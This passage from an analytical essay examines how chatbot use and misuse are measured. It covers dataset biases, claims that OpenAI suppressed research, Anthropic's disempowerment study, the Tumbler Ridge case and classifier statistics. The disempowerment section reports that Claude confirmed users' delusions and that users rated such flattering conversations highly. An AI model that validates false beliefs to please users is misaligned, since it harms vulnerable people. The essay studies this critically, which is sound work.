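Filtering therefore affects sexual content much as it affects gambling in the invented example. Its share of the filtered conversations would be about a quarter of its true share. The share for health and relationships would fall only from 37% to 31%, because people also discuss illness and colleagues at work.

If the lower figures did come from Anthropic's real users, the contrasts would be much weaker evidence about sampling rules. Claude's users differ from WildChat's, and Claude may refuse things that other models allow. The difference between 16.7% and 2.4% could then exist even if Anthropic had filtered nothing.

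The accounts of the study also don't make clear which edition of Anthropic's method the team reproduced, and this affects how far the 48% counts against the company. A work-only rule doesn't describe the January 2026 index well, because Anthropic kept personal conversations and coursework in that sample and counted them separately. The first index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, is a closer match. It analyzed more than four million Claude.ai conversations entirely in terms of occupations and their tasks.

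The 48% describes the Observatory's collection, not the share of Claude use that Anthropic now conceals. The newer editions report that more than half of Claude.ai conversations are something other than work. But the figure for personal conversations, 35%, doesn't show how many of them are sexual or abusive. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, criticizes recent company reports for not mentioning erotic or pornographic content at all. Some of that content may be counted under broader categories such as creative writing or role play.

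OpenAI did not respond. Anthropic replied that its reports address specific questions from its research teams, and that independent research matters. That is a defense of any single study, but Anthropic also decides which questions its teams ask. The company comes close to agreeing with this objection in *Enabling independent research*, which acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often answer the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers.

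### Who is in the Observatory's sample

On the same page, Anthropic also criticises the public datasets, saying they lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. This is the best objection to the Observatory's findings. If casual users are overrepresented, a work filter will remove a larger share of the collection than of real traffic, and the removed part may contain more sex and insults.

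But people who donate conversations may leave out embarrassing ones, as MINT Research notes, which would make sensitive use look rarer than it is. The two biases work in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, so the Observatory's 9% figure for sexual content could be too high or too low for chatbots in general.

The study's size, which critics also point to, is a smaller problem than it sounds. For a use with a 10% share, an estimate from 24,521 independent conversations would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The conversations aren't independent, since each person contributed about five on average, but even treating the 5,000 people as the sample only raises the margin to about 0.8 points. The company studies are far larger, but a larger sample doesn't correct for leaving out a group entirely.

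The Observatory's size does matter for rare uses. If one conversation in 10,000 involved preparing a serious crime, the Observatory would contain, on average, two or three such conversations, too few to support any useful conclusion about misuse that rare.

The data are also limited by age, since the newest conversations are from 2025. Within WildChat, conversations grew longer over time and contained more small talk, while the models mentioned less often that they were chatbots. The researchers interpret this as a rise in companionship. Sensitive exchanges became less common, possibly because the models' safeguards had improved.

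WildChat, however, is an unusual source for studying trends. Its creators offer free access to OpenAI's models on a public website, and visitors agree twice that their chats may be published. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's habits change over time, found huge spikes in the later data and ended its main analysis at September 2024. It also removed 3,099 IP addresses that looked like shared networks or were implausibly busy. Those addresses, fewer than one in 500, had produced 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. A few automated scripts or very busy networks can therefore shift WildChat's percentages substantially.

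Filtering out repetition also removes many conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about 1,017,000 English conversations from WildChat in its last cleaning step and kept 248,000 after removing those that repeated common phrasing. WildChat's standard public release had already excluded 1.54 million conversations that were automatically labeled toxic, nearly a third of the original collection, leaving 3.20 million.

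Without that figure, the Observatory's 16% for harassment and hate might look impossibly high. But it doesn't mean that a third of what people say to chatbots is toxic, because a free website that requires no account attracts people who want to write things they wouldn't put their name to, and automatic labels make mistakes. The outsiders' data, including WildChat's public release, has also been filtered.

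### ShareChat and other shared links

Another way to collect conversations is to use those that users have already made public. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok from links that people had shared between April 2023 and October 2025. These conversations show people using the companies' own products, whereas WildChat offers OpenAI's models on a third-party website.

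ShareChat consists of conversations that users chose to share by link, perhaps because they were funny, impressive or useful to a colleague. Someone who asks about a worrying lump, or spends an afternoon on dull spreadsheet work, probably won't share the conversation. ShareChat is therefore likely to miss both sensitive and routine conversations, which is a different bias from WildChat's.

The mix of products depends on where the links are found. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how users question a chatbot's answers, counted 129,584 conversations in a version of ShareChat filtered by language. ChatGPT supplied 73% of these, Grok 10% and Claude less than 1%. About 31% of the 244,484 links in a newer collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), came from ShareChat, and the rest came from its own search. ChatGPT accounts for 47% of the newer collection, Grok for 33% and Claude for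 3%.

Neither set of figures closely reflects how many people use each product, and a different mix of products could easily change an overall result. If Grok users discuss politics more than users of other products, as the Observatory found, politics will look more popular in sharetrawl than in ShareChat even if no one changed their habits.

Comparisons between ShareChat and WildChat have a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns that the differences it finds between the two combine the effects of how the conversations were collected, where the users live, which model versions they used and how each dataset preserved the answers. The same caution applies to the Observatory's comparison of models, because its Grok chats come partly from shared links, and people may share political arguments more readily than homework.

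### A panel and two surveys

The largest independent sample comes from the chat histories of recruited participants rather than from shared links. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 73,852 people in the United States who let researchers study their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults, or about one a week per person.

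Health is the most common of the panel's 28 subjects, ahead of work and making images. It accounts for one conversation in ten, rising to one in eight around five or six in the morning. OpenAI didn't filter out health questions, but it counts them under practical guidance, together with tutoring and how-to advice, so its broad categories don't show how common they are.

The two sources also count work differently. Rutgers assigns each conversation a main subject, and even in mid-morning only about one in nine is mainly about work. OpenAI classifies messages by whether they are part of someone's job, and 32% of them were in September. If a nurse asks about a drug interaction during her shift, Rutgers would probably count the conversation as health, while OpenAI would probably count the message as work.

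The Rutgers panel is also better than the Observatory on age and size, and it follows the same people for a year. But everyone in it chose to join, and people with something to hide had good reason not to, so the panel is a better guide to common uses than to abusive ones.

Surveys can reach people who would never share their chats. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults. *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent* reports that 42% used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for work tasks. These are shares of people, not messages, so someone who asks one work question a month counts as much as a programmer who asks two hundred.

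*Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes a working paper in which Bick and fellow economists compared the tasks for which surveyed workers say they use AI with the tasks in chat records from OpenAI and Microsoft. Some of the correlations were as low as 0.10, where 1 would mean that the two sources rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no connection. For directing an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43% of workers, the company records showed 0.0% use.

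Missing business accounts may explain part of that zero, since a manager is likely to use the version her employer pays for. The study's labels for conversations probably explain more. If a warehouse manager asks for a message telling the night shift that its hours have changed, she would say in a survey that she was running the warehouse, while a classifier given only the message would label it writing. The survey isn't necessarily more accurate, since she can misremember. But a finding of exactly zero for something so many people do at work is more likely to come from how the study sorted its conversations than from how managers behave.

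## Whether unfavourable findings are held back

A published study lists its own exclusions, but readers have no similar record of studies that a company finished but didn't release, or that its researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Evidence about those studies has to come from people inside the company, leaked documents or the courts.

### WIRED's report on OpenAI's economists

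In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. WIRED relied on four sources close to the situation, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left.

Tom Cunningham resigned from OpenAI in September 2025. His staff page at his new employer, METR (*Tom Cunningham*), lists him as a co-author of OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

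Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that WIRED saw, denying that he wanted OpenAI to avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI is also the company putting AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

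Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is a political strategist who became known for damage control for Bill Clinton and later worked for Airbnb and Coinbase. An executive whose job includes protecting OpenAI's reputation therefore has authority over researchers whose results could damage it. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that Lehane ever stopped a paper.

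The complaint predates Cunningham's resignation. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which included a group of economists.

OpenAI's job advertisements may reflect a change of emphasis. In an older advertisement, *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, the company called artificial general intelligence "a potential source of economic disruption". By 2025 it was describing its economists as a hub for "understanding and communicating" the economic implications of AI. The wording of job advertisements is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Cunningham's account.

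### What such testimony can establish

The testimony is fairly good evidence that some of OpenAI's economists felt pressure. Cunningham put his complaint in writing to people who could have contradicted him, and gave up a job at a highly sought-after employer.

The four sources' accounts are much weaker evidence that OpenAI held back any particular finding. In the Facebook case, the New York Times had both the shelved report and the executives' emails. No comparable OpenAI document seems to have become public, so outsiders can't judge whether an unpublished paper was alarming, badly done or both. The sources may also have been describing the same few disputes.

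Suppose an economist drafts a paper estimating that 50,000 clerks have lost their jobs because of ChatGPT, and her manager rejects it because the comparison group is poor. He may be right. To show that he was suppressing bad news, she would need to know whether he had approved an equally weak estimate of 50,000 jobs created, but authors usually see only what happened to their own drafts.

Pressure can also stop research before there is a paper to leak. If the economist expects another rejection, she may choose a safer subject next time.

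OpenAI's replies don't settle the question either. A research team can produce more work and still drop unfavourable results, so Friedlander's point about expansion is compatible with the accusation. Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems it describes, or that it should consider the consequences for the company before describing them.

### What OpenAI's economists have published since

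In April 2026 OpenAI's economists sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether AI might automate them, reorganise them, expand them or leave them largely unchanged. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that an occupation can survive even when AI can do many of its tasks, because customers may prefer to deal with a person or lower prices may raise demand. It adds that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern". The full report, OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, warns against overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact.

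OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), published in September, has a more cheerful tone. It describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, some of which become a regular part of their work. OpenAI lists both publications under Global Affairs on its website.

Chatterji has been reassuring in public too. According to 杨, in *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI cause unemployment?"), he told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in mid-2026 that the feared mass job losses had not happened and that even programming jobs had not fallen as expected.

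That may be an honest reading of mixed evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to other groups. Both results could be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in a shop would not count as employed in an exposed occupation in the first study or as unemployed in the second.

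OpenAI has also published less welcome results. Its April framework identifies jobs at risk of automation. Signals shows that the work-related share of messages fell by almost twenty percentage points in about two years, which is awkward for a company that sells ChatGPT as a tool for work. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis. But none of these publications estimates how many jobs ChatGPT has already eliminated, and job displacement was the main subject on which WIRED's sources said the company had grown cautious.

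Outside economists may make it harder for a developer to hold back unfavourable findings. OpenAI brings some in part-time to lead their own work, but this helps only if the economists can publish without the company's approval.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic has published a more damaging study of its own product. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined how often conversations with Claude might leave people worse at judging or running their own lives. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic.

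They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't match her values. Suppose a woman suspects her neighbours are spying on her. If Claude agrees, it may distort her view of reality. If she lets Claude decide whether the neighbours are bad people, she has handed over a value judgement. If she sends them a letter Claude wrote and later feels it wasn't her, her action didn't match her values.

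A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe. They drew 1.5 million consumer conversations from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and checked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The researchers then used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to group the cases and summarise each group.

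| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user acted on a distorted belief or adopted it | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user regretted an action taken with Claude's help | 0.018% |

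In the worst groups, Claude told people they were prophets or victims of organised stalking, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it.

These rates are low, but the headline figure of fewer than one in a thousand conversations counts only severe cases. The researchers analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality, roughly one in 200. Rates also differed widely between subjects, which the average does not show. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

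Some of the errors make the estimates too low. The first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following Claude's advice may not return to say so. Other errors could make the estimates too high. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure accepts a "severe" rating where the human chose "moderate". The sample contained about 1,140 conversations rated severe for distorting reality. If Claude had wrongly given that rating to one in every 2,000 conversations in the sample, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

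Two further results are more embarrassing for Anthropic than the rates. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to those models, since the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. They also found that users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general. Training Claude simply to please users could therefore make the problem worse.

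The study also weakens the defence that developers don't report harms because they are too hard to define or measure. Anthropic's researchers defined and counted disempowerment, which is vaguer than fraud and harder to spot in a transcript, and they published their classifier instructions.

### Anthropic's report on its own hiring

In October 2026 Anthropic's economists also published unwelcome news about the company's own hiring. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its AI agents did more of the work. They drew on employment records, usage logs, calendars, staff surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* ("Anthropic publishes an internal employment report").

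Between early 2025 and 2026, the share of juniors fell from 27% to 9% among new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% among all technical staff. In April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the admission in the report that none of Anthropic's measures for its own staff "directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

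These figures are shares, and the company was growing very fast. The number of junior technical hires fell only if total technical hiring grew less than threefold. The number of juniors on the staff almost certainly rose. Anthropic tripled in size in a year while its technical share fell from 61% to 56%. If the junior share fell over the same period, the company's junior technical staff grew to about 1.8 times its earlier size (3 × 56/61 × 14/21).

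The best-known figure needs similar care. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour worked by a person. They counted the agents' running time and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. An engineer can run several agents at once, and an hour of an agent's running time isn't necessarily worth an hour of the engineer's. Wilmers and colleagues also caution that more code isn't necessarily better code and that employees didn't adopt the tools at random.

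Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relates that outside researchers told the Guardian they doubted the motives and framing of Anthropic's report. The newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November, and the company didn't answer its request for comment. The report's bad news for graduates may appeal to investors, who could also read in it that Anthropic closes more sales per salesperson and produces more code per engineer.

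### When a warning helps the company

Critics had made this argument about Anthropic long before October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) makes the milder point that Anthropic gains users and investors by portraying its technology as revolutionary.

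Anthropic uses its research politically. In a policy paper, it cites its own labour study alongside the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that young people in exposed occupations are seeing weaker job growth. The employment report also calls for government policy on retraining and income support. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but publishing a warning that supports what the company already wants is weak evidence of its candour.

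Anthropic's economists have also published results that don't fit well with Amodei's warnings. In March 2026 they found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, and only tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25, as TechInformed reported. In July Peter McCrory, one of the company's economists, reviewed 18 months of its research and wrote that he didn't yet see a significant effect on the American labour market, according to Fortune (2026).

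Even so, research on jobs is a poor test, because almost any result suits somebody at the company. A large effect supports the chief executive's warnings and the sales pitch, while a small one reassures politicians who might otherwise restrict AI. The disempowerment study is a better test, because its findings seem unlikely to attract customers or please investors. It found that Claude had encouraged people's delusions and that customers rated such conversations highly. Anthropic may have gained a reputation for honesty by publishing it, but critics should want developers to be rewarded for publishing such findings.

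The study disproves the claim that developers never publish findings that hurt them, but it can't show that Anthropic has published all of its worst findings, and it provides no evidence about OpenAI.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Some information reaches the public only after a disaster. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The Wall Street Journal had reported this first.

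OpenAI's automated systems had flagged conversations about gun violence. The Standard, citing the Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do and that some thought the danger was real. OpenAI decided that the account didn't meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible or imminent plan to seriously hurt others. It contacted the Canadian police after the shooting.

| Fact | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned |
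|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account over violent content | June 2025 | February 2026, from the press |
| Staff considered telling the police, and OpenAI decided against it | June 2025 | February 2026, from the press |
| The shooter had a second account | Unclear | After the shooting, from OpenAI, under pressure from Canadian ministers |
| What she and ChatGPT wrote | June 2025, at least in part | Through lawsuits in late 2026 |

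OpenAI has since said it would refer the first account to the police if it found the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

Who made the decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs accuse Lehane's global affairs team of blocking a recommendation to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. On 21 September the province of British Columbia also sued, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had overruled the safety team. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says this claim comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The accusation against Lehane's team is unproven, but if a court accepted it, WIRED's point about the economists' reporting line would look more serious, because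 the same executive would have put the company's image first when lives were at stake.

In December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that the law didn't oblige it to warn the police, and that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the shooter's requests and pointed her towards professional help more than 500 times. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. Days before OpenAI filed, a judge had refused to keep those conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. A company may have decent reasons to want such material sealed, including the danger of imitators, but readers can't judge a charge of selective quotation without the rest of the text. OpenAI's own totals are also selective, since they don't show how ChatGPT answered when it didn't refuse.

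This case differs from a shelved study because OpenAI should not have published a teenager's chats before she had committed a crime. Its main failure, if it was one, was not reporting her to the police. But in 2025 it could have published its threshold for referring users to the police, the number of accounts it had banned for violent content, and how many of those it had reported. Canadian officials could then have challenged the threshold before anyone died. The same numbers would help OpenAI now, because its decision in June 2025 would look easier to defend if thousands of banned users had written similar things and never hurt anyone.

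Mental health is a less clear-cut case. Gizmodo mentions a New York Times report from November 2025 that OpenAI knew designing an addictive chatbot posed risks to users' mental health and went ahead anyway. OpenAI had already published some figures on users in crisis by then, so the report mainly added an account of what the company knew when it made its decisions.

### Registering studies in advance

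Medicine has faced the same problem. Drug companies used to publish the trials that went well and leave the others unpublished. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers entered it in a public register before recruiting patients. Anyone can search the register for trials that were never published.

Before looking at the data for a usage study, a developer could deposit a dated plan in a public register, giving the question, the sample, the classifier instructions and the publication deadline. If it registered ten studies and published seven, the public would know that three were missing and what they were about. The public could also check whether the developer had changed a study's question after seeing the results.

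Drug trials produce new data, but a developer's usage logs already exist. Its economists could therefore run the analysis privately and register only the studies whose results they liked. To prevent this, a registered plan should cover conversations that haven't happened yet, such as every tenth conversation in the first week of next March.

Registering studies in advance would largely settle whether developers drop those that turn out badly. It wouldn't reveal studies that nobody dared to propose, but a register with no questions about fraud or job losses would at least show that those topics were missing. Companies would also have to explain studies they abandoned for mundane reasons, such as a broken classifier.

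No developer appears to register its usage studies routinely. Anthropic came closest in March 2026, when, before any large effect on jobs had appeared, its economists set out a measure for detecting job losses. They hoped this would be more reliable than "post-hoc analyses", as Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) reports. The measure combines what AI could do in each occupation with what people use Claude for. Choosing the measure early makes it harder to switch to a more convenient one later, but doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing every result.

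Publishing on a regular schedule can also make unfavourable findings harder to hold back. Because Signals comes out every month, readers would notice if it dropped the figure for work-related use just as that figure was falling. The disempowerment study has no such schedule. It gives detailed rates for one week in December 2025 and a rising trend in a less reliable sample. Anthropic could find out whether the problem is growing by committing now to repeat the measurement every December, whatever it shows.

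## Whether harm can be reported as a rate

A promise to repeat a measurement every December helps only if the developer has a rate to measure again. Anthropic's disempowerment study produced a rate, which is unusual. Developers publish the share of use that goes to subjects such as writing, but for misuse they mostly publish counts of banned accounts or describe cases that Anthropic itself calls untypical. Some of the reasons are technical, and these apply much more to some harms than to others.

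### Why misuse is harder to count than recipes

Fraudsters usually disguise their requests, unlike people who want a recipe. Any published rate of fraud would therefore cover only the fraud that is visible in the conversation.

Developers also miss harm that is visible in conversations. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its blocks had missed some content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. A stricter threshold raises the number of flagged conversations even if users write the same things as before.

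Some traffic goes unchecked. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. They were contractors, not the general public, but a count of blocked requests for those months would have left out everything they asked there.

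The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude in places where the company doesn't offer it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and such networks replace each account that Anthropic bans. Banning the whole network would add more than 20,000 to the count of banned accounts, though they all belonged to one operator. The number of people who used Claude through the network could be lower or higher than the number of accounts.

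### How false positives swamp a rare use

The most serious technical problem is arithmetic. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Suppose that both are 99%, and that 1 conversation in 10,000 is about writing malware. In a million conversations the classifier would produce these results:

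| | Malware | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier finds all but one of the malware conversations, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the conversations it flags are about malware. A company that published the flagged share as its malware rate would report 1.01%, about a hundred times the true figure of 0.01%. The specificity would have to be about 99.99% for half of the flags to be right.

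The same classifier would be accurate enough for measuring a common use such as cooking. If 10% of conversations were about cooking, it would flag 10.8%. Developers can therefore publish shares for common uses from automatic labels alone.

A statistician can try to correct for the errors. If *f* is the flagged share, the true share is

(*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, this gives the true rate, 0.01%. But it works only if the company knows its specificity almost exactly. If the company believed the classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless conversations when it actually flagged 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. If it believed the figure was 1.1%, the corrected rate would be below zero.

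A developer therefore has a good reason not to publish its classifiers' flags as a rate of misuse, but this doesn't mean that no rate is possible.

### What human readers could add

The simplest alternative is to have people read a random sample, but a use this rare would appear only about once in 10,000 conversations. If the readers found exactly one example in a sample of that size, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, which is too wide to be of much use.

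The company would do better to use the classifier to choose which conversations people read. From the same random sample of a million conversations, reviewers could read all 10,098 that were flagged and a random 10,000 of the rest.

- Among the flagged conversations they would find the 99 about malware. Another random million would contain a few more or fewer, so the 95% range is about 80 to 120.
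- Among the 10,000 others they would most likely find none. That doesn't prove that the classifier missed nothing. When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n*, here 3 in 10,000, so the classifier could have missed up to about 300 in the million.

The company could then publish a rate of between roughly 80 and 420 per million, or 0.008% to 0.042%. The top of this range is five times the bottom, but the range rules out the 1% estimate from the classifier alone. Most of the uncertainty comes from the conversations that the classifier didn't flag. The company could reduce it by reading more of the conversations that were nearly flagged, where missed cases are most likely.

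One person would need about a year to read 20,000 conversations at five minutes each. Companies of this size can afford that, but staff would be reading private chats. Readers also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 of the harmless flagged conversations as malware, they would add about ten to the 99. They can't recognise a well-disguised request either, so the company would have to describe the result as malware work that is visible in the text.

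### Bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Anthropic's half-yearly figures for Claude have none of this apparatus. They are plain counts.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversed, as a share of appeals | Sent to the child-abuse clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 pieces of content |
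| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 reports |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't give its total number of accounts, and its business was growing very fast, so the share of accounts it banned may have risen by much less. The ban counts alone therefore don't show how much misuse changed, either in this period or in early 2025, when bans fell by 37%.

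The grounds for a ban may have changed too. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it acted against users who had violated its Usage Policy. By January 2026, its stated grounds also included violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The newer totals may therefore include people whose only offence was to use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason, so readers can't separate those people from users banned for fraud or spying.

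Enforcement also changes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its systems for finding violations in August and September. The count for the second half of 2026 could easily rise again even if users' behavior stays the same.

The appeal figures are just as easy to misread. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) ("Outrageous: Claude bans 11.4 million accounts in half a year, and only 42,000 win on appeal") took the 10.5% success rate as evidence that appeals are nearly pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender. It also assumed that most of those who appealed were serious users and developers. The figures don't show this, or that the 398,000 appeals came from 398,000 different people.

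Anthropic reversed only 0.4% of its bans, but that doesn't show that nearly all of them were right either, because owners appealed only about 3.5% of them. Somebody running a thousand fake accounts probably won't appeal, but neither will a student who finds it quicker to open a new account. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes. If mistakes were as common among unappealed bans as among appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. Both estimates assume that Anthropic judged the appeals correctly, though it was reviewing its own decisions.

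The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in the latest period. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to admit them. A second team could settle this by re-examining a few thousand randomly chosen banned accounts without knowing which had appealed.

The child-safety column has also changed over time. Until mid-2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. It later added classifiers that can recognise new material, and began counting reports instead of pieces of content. In the latest period, Anthropic attributes 12,614 reports to hash matching, 2,018 to the classifier for new material, and 193 to other offences such as grooming.

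So the new classifier explains only a small part of the increase. Reports from hash matching alone were about twenty times the total for early 2025, although the change of unit makes the comparison rough. More people may have uploaded abuse images, or images of every kind, or Anthropic may have scanned more of them. Anthropic could narrow down the cause by publishing the number of images it scanned. Readers could then calculate the rate of known abuse material per million images, and nobody would have to look at any conversations.

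### A share of offenders is not a share of users

Percentages can mislead in the same way as counts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and found that 560 of them (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware.

All 832 accounts in the denominator belonged to known offenders, so they don't help to estimate the share of all Claude users who wrote malware with it. If Claude had ten million users, and these 560 were the only ones who did, the share would be 0.0056%, or about 1 in 18,000. The real share could be higher or lower.

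The 67.3% may not be accurate even for banned attackers in general. Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity they could match to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Malware authors were probably more likely to qualify, because malware leaves code in the conversation, while a deceptive email looks much like any other email.

The percentages are still useful to people who defend networks. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a network. Those accounts averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's risk scale from 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A security team could reasonably infer that attackers who use Claude this way deserve attention first.

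The trend is weaker evidence. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. The share would also have risen if investigators had started to ignore petty offenders, even with no new attackers. They also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a subset chosen for its detail can't establish that. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to find the highest-risk accounts, so a repeat of the study would probably find more of them for that reason alone.

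### The rate that Anthropic gave investors

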